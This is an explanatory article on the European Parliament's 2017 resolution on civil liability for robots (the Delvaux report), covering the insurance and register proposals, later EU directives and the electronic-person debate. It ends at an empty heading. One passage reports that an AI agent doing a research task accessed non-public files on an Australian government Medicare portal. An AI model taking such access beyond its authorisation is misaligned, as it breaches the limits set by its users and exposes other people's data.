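# The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics (the Delvaux report)

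## What the resolution is and how Parliament adopted it

The resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics is a formal request for legislation that the European Parliament sent to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on 16 February 2017. Parliament wanted an EU law on who pays when a robot injures people or damages their property. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report for a committee and steers it to a vote, and the text is often called the Delvaux report. Parliament suggested a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a code of conduct for engineers and a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. It also raised the idea of eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic person".

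The resolution is not legally binding. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, then amend and adopt it. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal if a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, support the request. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons, as Parliament explained in the press release reproduced in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

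In paragraph 65 of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members of the European Parliament asked for a directive, a type of EU law that sets a result and leaves each member state to achieve it through national law. They named Article 114 TFEU as the legal basis, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market. In paragraph 51, they wanted the new law to address legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, or by 2027 to 2032.

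The resolution opens with 35 recitals, lettered "whereas" clauses in which Parliament gave its reasons but made no requests. Its opinions and requests follow in 68 numbered paragraphs. An annex sets out what the directive should contain and includes a Charter on Robotics made up of ethical codes and model licences. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions, which included compulsory insurance and ended with the electronic person. In the annex, it used stronger wording, writing that an obligatory insurance scheme "should be established".

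The resolution relies on a few ideas from liability law. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. Under a fault rule, the pedestrian has to show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Under strict liability, the pedestrian needs to prove only the injury and a causal link between it and the robot's harmful functioning. Parliament also proposed a "risk management approach", under which the person who pays is the one able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, and it left the choice between the two to the Commission. One law could do both, since strict liability is about what the victim must prove and risk management is about who pays. A legal person is an entity other than a human being that can hold rights and duties of its own, such as a company, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages out of its own assets. A robot is not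 a legal person, so it cannot owe the pedestrian damages.

Parliament argued in recitals AD to AI that Europe needed new rules for robots. Existing law works when a court can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a robot that keeps learning after it is sold may do something nobody foresaw. The Product Liability Directive of 1985, the EU law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products, helps only victims who can prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Parliament concluded in recital AF that the traditional rules "will not suffice" for robots able to take autonomous decisions, because they would not make it possible to identify who has to pay.

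That conclusion is too strong for the premises around it. Two recitals earlier, Parliament conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not require anyone to have foreseen the harm. In recital AE it added that the existing rules on producers and users do apply to robots. The recitals support a narrower claim, that victims may find it hard to prove their case and that the answer may differ between member states, which is still a decent reason to ask for a directive.

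### From research project to committee report

RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on the regulation of robotics, laid the groundwork for the resolution. Delvaux credits the project, and National Law Review describes the resolution as based on a series of RoboLaw reports. On 20 January 2015, Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) set up a working group on legal questions about robotics and artificial intelligence, mainly to draft civil law rules. The group also included members of the committees on industry, the internal market and employment, and it heard experts from what JURI called very diverse backgrounds. JURI describes the group in the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version it sent to plenary.

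Delvaux's first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. Its 22 pages included a warning about human survival that the committee later cut. In June the Scientific Foresight Unit, part of Parliament's research service, published an expert study on the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) lists employment, privacy, safety and civil liability among the risks the study raised. The Scientific Foresight Unit also helped to draw up the Charter on Robotics.

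Six other committees then sent in opinions, which is why a text on civil liability covers so many other subjects. The transport committee contributed a paragraph on finishing the Galileo navigation satellites, and the industry committee contributed one on 5G networks and net neutrality. The environment committee supplied material on precision farming and on households that both produce and consume electricity. JURI copied much of this nearly word for word. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files, lists 926 amendments in the dossier. The chapter on liability takes up 11 of the finished resolution's 68 paragraphs.

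Each opinion passed in its own committee by a wide margin. The environment committee backed its opinion by 61 votes to none, the industry committee by 54 to 1 with 3 abstentions, and the internal market committee by 35 to 1 with 1 abstention. The transport committee's vote was the closest of these, at 22 to 5. JURI adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. In the committee's press release that day, the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017), Delvaux said that "we urgently need to create a robust European legal framework". The committee report sent to plenary was dated 27 January.

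### The plenary debate and the vote

Members debated the report in Strasbourg on the evening of 15 February. The European Parliament's verbatim record, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017; Polish for "civil law rules on robotics"), contains speeches in more than a dozen languages. Delvaux told the chamber she would accept either strict liability or risk management, as long as somebody made good the damage. Much of the debate was about the electronic person and the effect of robots on jobs.

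Two passages on jobs in the committee report divided Parliament. In recital K, JURI worried that robots might take over much of human work without new jobs replacing those lost, and that pension and welfare systems would suffer if governments did not change how they taxed. It therefore said that a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for each robot in use, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. In paragraph 44, it called for an inclusive debate on new employment models and the future of tax and social systems, including the possible introduction of a general basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work.

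Delvaux defended the second passage by arguing that the future of employment was uncertain. Some studies predicted mass job losses, others expected new jobs to replace the lost ones, and nobody could say which were right. If work did become scarce, people would still need enough to live on with dignity, so she wanted a rational discussion, informed by experts, of a universal income and how to fund it, and she opposed ending that debate before it began. Guillaume Balas, a French Social Democrat, pointed out that the report asked only for a basic income to be considered, not introduced. Some supporters were much more certain than Delvaux about job losses. Dario Tamburrano of Italy told members that the Bank of England expected half of British jobs to disappear by 2020, which did not happen.

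The opponents made different arguments. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion, said that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere, leaving Europeans to use robots that others had created. Michał Boni of Poland, from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech member of the same group, thought that basic income had nothing to do with the civil law of robots and should not be in the report. Research commissioner Carlos Moedas, speaking for the Commission, cited a 2015 finding from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany that companies which use robots intensively are less likely to move production to low-wage regions. That is weak evidence against taxing robots, since companies that mean to stay in Europe may also be the ones that buy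 robots.

Parliament adopted the resolution the next day. Its press release gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but *Civil law rules on robotics*, in its Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes that Article 225 required in a chamber of 751 seats.

Members did not pass the committee report as it stood. Parltrack lists separate roll calls on recital K and on each half of paragraph 44, so that members could strike out a passage and keep what surrounded it. These are the three cuts that changed the substance:

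| Committee report, 27 January 2017 | Adopted resolution, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|
| Recital K: examine a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using them, to fund support and retraining | Gone |
| Paragraph 44: analyse scenarios for social security, and open a debate that includes a general basic income | Only the analysis of scenarios remains |
| Paragraph 59(g): consider an instrument that lets consumers claim compensation collectively from manufacturers | Gone |

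Plenary also made smaller changes. It added a recital crediting the Scientific Foresight Unit. JURI had asked for a review of the rules on cameras and sensors in robots, but plenary asked only for clarification under the General Data Protection Regulation. The cut to the recitals also shifted their lettering, so recital K of the adopted text, on the concentration of wealth in few hands, was recital L in the committee's version.

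Press coverage focused on the robot tax. JURI had only suggested examining the idea, and had done so in a recital, which is not a request. Insurance Journal (2017) nevertheless reported that lawmakers had rejected a proposal to impose the tax on owners, and that the robotics industry hailed the decision. On basic income, too, members voted down only a call for a debate.

Clause 59(g) attracted far less notice, though it was the only one of the three that concerned civil liability. A software fault in a mass-produced robot could cause modest damage to thousands of households. Few of them would find it worthwhile to sue the manufacturer on their own, and the usual remedy is a collective claim. Even here, JURI had only listed collective claims among the options for the Commission to consider.

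Delvaux was pleased that her report had passed but unhappy with the changes to it. She blamed the Liberals (ALDE), the EPP and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), and accused them of ignoring the possible effects on the job market. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) quotes her tweet about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". She had a point about the wording of paragraph 44, because the majority had removed a call for debate. That same morning, the EPP Group's *AI* (2017) had presented the resolution as the start of "a timely debate on a wide range of issues". Still, Pospíšil's objection was fair, since a member could want a debate on basic income and think that a request for a liability directive was the wrong place to begin it.

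On 7 February, Parliament had also invited the public to comment on robotics and AI, and its French press release on the vote pointed readers to that consultation.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission had been friendly to the initiative from the start but had promised nothing. *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (European Commission, 2017) introduces the speech in which the Commission first reacted to the committee report. The speaker welcomed the initiative as coming "at the right time". Moedas took the same position in the plenary debate, where he stood in for the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová.

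He thanked Delvaux for a "crucial report" and addressed the request for a law on liability. He said EU legislation already covered robots, naming the rules on machinery, general product safety and data protection. The Commission was looking at whether they needed adjusting. He accepted that innovators, investors and consumers all needed legal certainty, and that the complexity of digital technology made it particularly hard to determine who was liable when something failed. The Commission had begun consulting on liability for autonomous systems in January and was evaluating the Product Liability Directive with new technologies in mind. It also planned cross-border corridors for testing automated cars, and experience from such tests would help it design a legal framework.

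Moedas told members that their proposals for a directive needed "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis of their impact and consequences" before the Commission could draw conclusions, including on whether any legislation was necessary. He did not mention the register, compulsory insurance, the compensation fund, the agency or the electronic person in either of his two speeches. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, said he was a little surprised at how reserved the Commission was, given that a hacker could already stop somebody's self-driving car on the motorway.

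The Commission replied in writing on 16 May 2017, within three months of the vote, in a document listed in Parliament's procedure file as SP(2017)310. According to National Law Review, the Commission announced initiatives on EU law about unsafe and defective products, on the certification and insurance of self-driving cars, and on research, which was to get significant funding. The Commission therefore addressed liability through existing product rules and measures for self-driving cars. Its initiatives did not include the general directive on robots that Parliament had requested in paragraph 65.

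## Registration, insurance and a compensation fund for harm caused by robots

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament argued that a new law was needed because robots that keep learning after they are sold can cause harm that nobody foresaw. This argument is weaker if the 1985 Product Liability Directive already covered much of that harm.

### What the 1985 directive already covered

In recital AH, Parliament wrongly stated that *Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* can cover only damage caused by a robot's "manufacturing defects", which are flaws in a particular unit, such as a badly soldered brake sensor. Under Article 6, a product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account. This definition is wide enough to include a bad design shared by every unit or a missing safety warning, and Article 7(f)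 expressly mentions defects that come from "the design of the product".

A robot that can teach itself to cut across cycle lanes arguably lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and lacked it when sold, because it could already learn to do so. The unforeseeable behaviour that worried Parliament therefore does not by itself defeat a claim.

The directive is hard to use for other reasons. Parliament's point about the burden of proof, also in recital AH, is much stronger, since someone who cannot inspect the robot's software may never prove the defect. The producer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, or that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. Lawyers call the second of these the development risk defence, and it is the closest thing in the directive to the gap Parliament described. Article 15 lets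 each member state abolish this defence, so the gap is wider in some countries than in others.

The EU's Court of Justice had already made product liability claims somewhat easier to prove. According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, the court held in 2015 that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it allowed national courts to presume both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence. The same reasoning might apply to a fleet of delivery robots with far too many collisions, without anyone having to explain what any one robot had learned.

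Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study requested by JURI, rejects the idea of a legal vacuum. Even if somebody invented a time machine overnight and it injured a user the next day, a judge could apply the ordinary rules on fault. Bertolini objects instead that general rules make litigation expensive and its outcome hard to predict. Victims brought few cases under the 1985 directive and won even fewer. These problems are a sounder reason for a new law than the one given in recital AH.

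### Which robots, and what the register was for

Parliament's scheme starts with a definition of a "smart robot", and the resolution contains two. In paragraph 1, Parliament asked the Commission to take five characteristics into account:

- the robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data
- it learns from experience and interaction, which Parliament marked as optional
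- it has "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body
- it adapts its behaviour to the environment
- it is not alive in the biological sense

The annex lists only four characteristics of a smart robot. It leaves out the absence of life, lists learning without calling it optional, and refers to "the form of the robot's physical support" instead of requiring a minimum of physical support. The change to learning matters most, because a warehouse robot that steers around obstacles but never learns is a smart robot under paragraph 1 and may not be one under the annex. Yet Parliament wanted new rules because learning makes robots unpredictable, and this reason hardly applies to such a robot.

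The register was to cover "advanced robots", a term that Parliament did not define. Parliament left the Commission to set the criteria and suggested that a new European agency might run the system. The annex gives traceability as a purpose of the register. Under the scheme outlined in paragraph 59(e), each robot would have a registration number, much like a car's number plate, linking it to its compensation fund. Anyone who dealt with the robot, even without knowing its owner, could look up who had paid into the fund and what limits applied to claims for property damage.

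Parliament phrased most of the scheme more firmly in the annex than in the numbered paragraphs:

| Proposal | Numbered paragraphs | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Register | "should be introduced" where relevant and necessary for specific categories (2) | "should be introduced" |
| Compulsory insurance | "could be" a possible solution (57); an option to consider (59(a)) | "should be established" |
| Compensation fund | "could" supplement insurance (58) | "should" supplement insurance |
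| Limited liability for those who pay into the fund | An option to consider (59(c)) | No mention |
| One general fund, or one for each category of robot | An option to consider (59(d)) | No mention |

The firmer wording probably counts for more, because the directive that Parliament requested was meant to follow the annex.

### Who would be liable, and who would pay

Parliament left the Commission to choose between strict liability and risk management. Bertolini would combine them by imposing strict liability on the single party best placed to control the risk and insure against it.

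In paragraph 56, Parliament set out the principle that, once the responsible parties are known, their liability should be proportional to the instructions the robot received and to its degree of autonomy. The greater the robot's capacity to learn and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Parliament also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills the robot taught itself.

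These ideas are difficult to apply together because greater autonomy increases the trainer's responsibility but also makes it more likely that the robot taught itself the harmful behaviour. The trainer might be the manufacturer, who trained the software on millions of examples, or the shop owner who showed the robot the way to the loading bay. Proportional shares could also hurt the victim, who might have to collect part of the money from each party. The 1985 directive avoids this by making producers jointly liable when more than one is responsible, so the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. Paragraph 56 works better as a rule for dividing the cost among the parties afterwards.

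Parliament modelled its proposal for robot insurance on car insurance. Car insurance covers the acts and failures of people, but Parliament said that insurance for robots should take into account "all potential responsibilities in the chain". Paragraph 59(a) would require either producers or owners to buy the cover, but the annex suggests placing the duty on producers.

The fund would pay when no insurance did, as similar funds do for victims of uninsured drivers. Under paragraph 59(b) it would also serve other purposes, which Parliament did not name. Paragraph 59(d) leaves open whether to create one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, and whether contributions should be one-off or regular. A general fund would be large, but makers of low-risk robots such as lawnmowers would subsidise makers of delivery robots. Separate funds would be fairer but smaller, so one bad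 accident could empty a new one. A one-off fee at the point of sale is easy to collect, and the fund would already have the money if the manufacturer later went bankrupt. Regular contributions could be raised if a type of robot proved dangerous.

Under paragraph 59(c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could have limited liability in return for paying into a compensation fund or jointly taking out insurance. In paragraph 52, however, Parliament insisted that, except in cases of damage to property, the law should not restrict damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The two paragraphs are consistent if the limit in 59(c) applies only to property damage. Paragraph 59(e) supports this reading, since it mentions limits on the fund's liability "in case of damage to property". Limited liability for injuries could also be compatible with paragraph 52 if the fund paid whatever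 the contributor did not. The victim would then still receive full compensation, provided that the fund had enough money.

### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a delivery robot has learned to save time by cutting across a cycle lane. It knocks down a cyclist, causing €40,000 in medical costs and lost wages, and wrecks her €3,000 bicycle, which she uses only privately. Suppose also that lawmakers had enacted Parliament's scheme with strict liability, compulsory insurance for producers and a €2,000 limit on property claims against anyone who pays into the fund. These figures are invented. The last column applies *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive.

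| | 1985 directive | Parliament's 2017 scheme | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must prove | Damage, defect and the link between them | Damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning | Damage, defect and the link between them, with help from presumptions |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | The producer's insurer, or the fund if there is no insurance | The manufacturer, or a company such as the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
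| What she receives if she wins | €42,500 | €42,000 | €43,000 |

The 1985 figure is €500 lower because that directive excludes the first €500 (originally 500 ECU) of property damage. Under the 2017 scheme she loses €1,000 of the bicycle's value because of the hypothetical limit, unless the fund makes up the difference. She is much more likely to receive the €40,000, though, because she does not have to prove that the robot was defective. Under the 1985 directive she may get nothing from the manufacturer, either because she cannot prove the defect or because the development risk defence succeeds. She would then have to sue the delivery company under national law and, in many cases, prove that it was careless.

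The 2024 directive still requires a defect but makes it easier to prove. Once the cyclist has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under Article 7, the court considers a product's ability to keep learning, among other circumstances, when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the robot's software can no longer escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale.

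However, the new directive keeps the development risk defence. Unless national law removes that defence, a manufacturer still pays nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect while the robot was under its control. The directive therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved for the kind of accident that most worried Parliament in 2017.

### Objections to compulsory insurance

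Compulsory insurance is reasonable for a robot that moves among strangers, provided insurers offer it at a tolerable price. Small firms are the most exposed to that price, since a large carmaker can absorb a premium that would bankrupt a start-up with ten prototypes. Parliament acknowledged in a later resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), that the financial risk weighs heavily on small companies trying to insure and fund their research. But without insurance, an injured cyclist bears the cost of an accident if the start-up cannot pay, and one serious claim may bankrupt the start-up anyway.

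It is uncertain whether insurers would offer this cover. They price risks from past claims, and a new kind of robot has none. In 2020, Parliament accepted that this lack of data makes it difficult to offer suitable policies, and feared that without intervention the market would produce disproportionately high premiums. It hoped that data from the machines would help insurers to model the risk. Limits on compensation would also help, by capping what an insurer could lose, but they could leave victims without full compensation. If insurance is compulsory, insurers can also keep a new product off the market by refusing to cover it, which is a fairly strong argument for applying the requirement to only a few types of robot at first.

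Another objection is that one rule would have to fit very different machines. A surgical robot, a toy and a tractor injure people in different ways, and hospitals already have insurance. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Commission-appointed Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, concluded that no single solution could suit the whole range of risks. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticised that report for the "excessive diversity" of what it covered. Parliament had partly anticipated the objection in 2017, since it wanted registration and considered insurance only for "specific categories of robots", but it never took the difficult step of naming those categories.

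### From the resolution to EU law

The expert group recommended strict liability for people who operate risky technology, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. If several people operate a system, liability should fall on the one with the most control over the risk, which is close to Parliament's risk management approach. The group thought compulsory insurance was more suitable where harm is more frequent or severe and the operator is less able to pay. It saw compensation funds as a way to protect victims who are entitled to damages but cannot collect them. The proposals resemble those of 2017, but the experts were more selective about when each measure should apply. They also found that existing national law gave victims at least basic protection.

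The European Parliament adopted its second resolution on the subject on 20 October 2020, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. This one does cite the 2017 resolution, in its opening list of references, and it includes a complete draft regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems on an official list would be strictly liable and would have to hold insurance. They could not escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. If the list had included delivery robots, the cyclist could have claimed compensation without proving fault or a defect. For all other AI systems, the law would presume the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

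The draft also departed from the 2017 text by limiting compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious economic loss. If one accident harmed several people and their claims exceeded the limit, each would receive proportionally less. Four people with injuries worth €1 million each would get €500,000 apiece. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, in which Parliament opposed limiting damages for injuries just because a machine caused them. The victims could still sue the producer under the Product Liability Directive, but they would have to prove a defect.

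Parliament also changed its position on the fund. It now opposed an EU compensation mechanism paid for with public money, and encouraged member states to set up temporary funds only for exceptional cases. This did not fully reject the original idea, because the 2017 fund would have been financed by contributions.

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that contained neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, the directive would have given victims a rebuttable presumption of causality and allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The page mentions Parliament's 2020 resolution as background but not the 2017 one. Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally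 withdrew it that October.

In a July 2025 study, Bertolini had argued that adopting the proposal unchanged would be worse than withdrawing it, because it would write a complicated and ineffective system into EU law. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with one operator liable to the victim and able to recover money from others afterwards. He warned that without common rules each country would write its own, and cited Germany's law on automated driving. The Commission withdrew the proposal without replacing it with strict liability.

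That leaves the 2024 directive as the main EU law on compensation for harm caused by robots. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. None of the new directive's articles refers to the 2017 resolution, although some deal with the same problems. For example, software now counts as a product, and member states may use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Manufacturers do not have to buy insurance, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. Under Article 15, national law may not limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so a member state could not introduce the limited liability described in paragraph 59(c) of the resolution for claims under this directive.

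The AI Act's EU database is the closest equivalent to Parliament's proposed register. Under Articles 49 and 71 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers must enter most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, such as software for sorting job applications. They register each system once, not each copy of it, so a cyclist hit by a robot could not use the database to find its owner. Annex III also does not list delivery robots.

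### Software without a body

The resolution's definition fits a delivery robot well but an AI agent badly. An agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by searching websites and running code. In June 2026, an agent from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that the agent was working on a health research task. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

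Such an agent exchanges data with its environment, adapts its behaviour and is not alive, but it has no body. On the natural reading, it is therefore not a smart robot, and nobody would have to register it. If the servers it runs on counted as its "minor physical support", the requirement would exclude no program, since every program runs on a computer. The annex makes the scope less clear, because its provisions on liability mention both robots and artificial intelligence. Parliament cleared this up in its 2020 draft, which covered AI systems whether they were "software-based or embedded in hardware devices".

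A better definition would not guarantee compensation. If a similar breach occurred in the EU, the agent would be a product under the 2024 directive, but a government could not claim because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, so reading a file would not count as damage. People whose personal data the agent had exposed would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive does not change. If a defective agent instead deleted somebody's family photographs, its manufacturer could be liable for the resulting loss.

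## The proposal to treat some robots as "electronic persons"

In paragraph 59(f) of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the possibility that a robot could itself owe damages for an accident. Insurance and compensation funds change where the money comes from, but a human being or a company still owes the damages. The proposal was the last of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to study when assessing the impact of a future law. It would create a legal status "in the long run" under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament added that the status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently.

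In paragraph 56, Parliament stated that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. This is consistent with paragraph 59(f), which concerns a later stage, but Parliament did not say what would have to change before a robot could bear responsibility.

The proposal also did not say how sophisticated the robot must be. Recital AA defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control or influence, which does little to limit which robots could qualify. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reports an objection from a participant in a Utrecht University seminar on the proposal that even the Game of Life, a simulation based on a few simple rules, arguably takes decisions.

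### How the wording changed

Delvaux's draft of May 2016 went considerably further than the text Parliament adopted:

| | 2016 draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| When to create the status | No indication | "in the long run" |
| What it involves | "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Responsibility for making good damage |
| Robots that decide or deal with others independently | The status applies | The status "possibly" applies |
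| Effect of greater autonomy on human responsibility | Other parties' responsibility falls | The trainer's responsibility grows |
| Who is responsible for now | No statement | A human |

JURI made these changes before it sent its report to plenary. Genethique's article on the committee vote, *European Parliament*, quotes the revised clause from a compromise amendment that JURI adopted on 12 January 2017.

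The change on autonomy matters about as much as the loss of "rights". Under the draft, other people's responsibility would shrink as a robot became more autonomous, so part of the damages might be owed by no one unless the robot itself was liable. In a recital, Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it does, and said the question of legal status was becoming more urgent. Under the adopted text, the trainer's responsibility grows with the robot's autonomy, which leaves no obvious share of responsibility for the robot.

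In paragraph 59(b), Parliament asked the Commission to consider a fund that would "not only" pay for uninsured damage, but the sentence doesn't include what else the fund would do. The missing part is in the 2016 draft, where the fund would also have allowed financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments to robots for their services, though compensation would have remained its main purpose. A delivery robot, for example, could have earned a fee for each parcel and built up money of its own.

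Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment to this clause by Delvaux herself. The amendment adds no words, so it must have deleted some, most likely the ending. The words "not only" apparently remained in the final text by mistake.

Newspapers kept quoting the old wording after the committee vote. The Irish Times' *EU report calls for European robotics agency* describes electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* repeats the call, which JURI had removed, for rules on how machines can be held responsible. The law firm Pinsent Masons also quoted the draft after the vote, explaining that the new text was not yet public. Much of the public therefore first heard of the proposal in a version that gave robots rights.

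### The case for electronic persons

Supporters usually draw an analogy with companies, which are legal persons although they have no minds. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, traces this kind of personhood to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted it to monasteries. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that the EU should give robots a similar legal personality, and that this "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot". She is right that a legal person does not need a mind, so the law could recognise electronic persons, but this does not show that recognising them would be useful.

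One possible use of the status is to compensate accident victims. Suppose one firm builds a robot, another trains it, the owner modifies it and a third firm updates its software. After an accident, each blames the others. If the robot had its own assets, the victim could claim against it without waiting for the four to settle who was responsible. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Social Democrat, gave a similar reason for his vote, saying the status could help victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed", according to the European Parliament's record of members' explanations, *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017).

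The other use is in contracts. In recital AG, Parliament argued that machines which choose their partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts make the traditional rules "inapplicable". If a hotel's purchasing software orders 5,000 towels at a price nobody at the hotel has approved, the supplier needs to know who must pay. If the software were an electronic person, it could be the buyer.

However, the supplier would probably prefer to contract with the hotel, because the hotel has more money than the software. The law can arrange that without creating a new kind of person. The model law on automated contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law in 2024, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Recital AG raises a real question, but calling the traditional rules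 "inapplicable" is an exaggeration.

### Nevejans and the open letter

JURI had received expert advice against the idea before it voted. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the committee, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, called robot personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She argued that a company can act in law only because human beings act on its behalf. If a human also acts on the robot's behalf, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law itself, which she thought impossible then and probably for a long time to come.

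She also asked which rights would follow, such as whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. The salary example had some basis in the draft, which mentioned payments to robots. She thought the status would blur the line between humans and machines and might revive people's fear of artificial beings.

The argument about rights works better against the draft than against the adopted text, which mentions only responsibility for damage. Companies have no right to annual leave, and legislators could give robots even fewer rights. A fiction with humans behind it isn't necessarily pointless either, since companies are useful because their assets are separate from their owners'. It is harder to answer Nevejans's more practical objection that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would be far more effective at compensating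 victims.

She also recommended banning the expression "robots' liability" because it implies that the robot itself is liable. In the numbered paragraphs, JURI replaced it with liability for damage caused by robots, but the annex still refers to "the liability of robots".

In March 2018, Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. Delcker counted 156 signatories from 14 countries in April, among them computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog. The signatories supported European rules for robotics but called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018).

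UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the letter in translation. The signatories began by denying that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove, and blamed that belief on an inflated view of what robots could do. They then rejected three possible models for the status:

- If robots had the status of natural persons, they would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with the rights of humans.
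- The status of a company presupposes human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot has none.
- A trust, in which a trustee manages assets for somebody else's benefit, is complicated, would not settle who is liable, and still needs a human trustee.

Parliament had not proposed the first model, so that part of the letter is irrelevant. The objection about companies is stronger, but the law could answer it by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative. The electronic person would then look very much like a company that owns one robot, which a business can already set up. The need for a trustee is also a weak objection for anyone who only wants a fund that somebody manages.

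Other critics suspected the proposal was a way to protect industry. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who signed the letter, told Delcker it was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Gizmodo Australia noted that corporate personhood shields owners and employees, and asked whether the makers and owners of robots would get the same protection.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) developed this worry more carefully in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that legislators can make almost anything a legal person and can choose which rights and duties it has. But they objected that people could use an electronic person to escape the consequences of their own conduct, while victims would struggle to hold the machine to account.

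Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought and sold tin to stabilise its price. It ran out of money in 1985. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the council's creditors could not recover the debts from the member states, because the council was a separate legal person.

### Delvaux's reply

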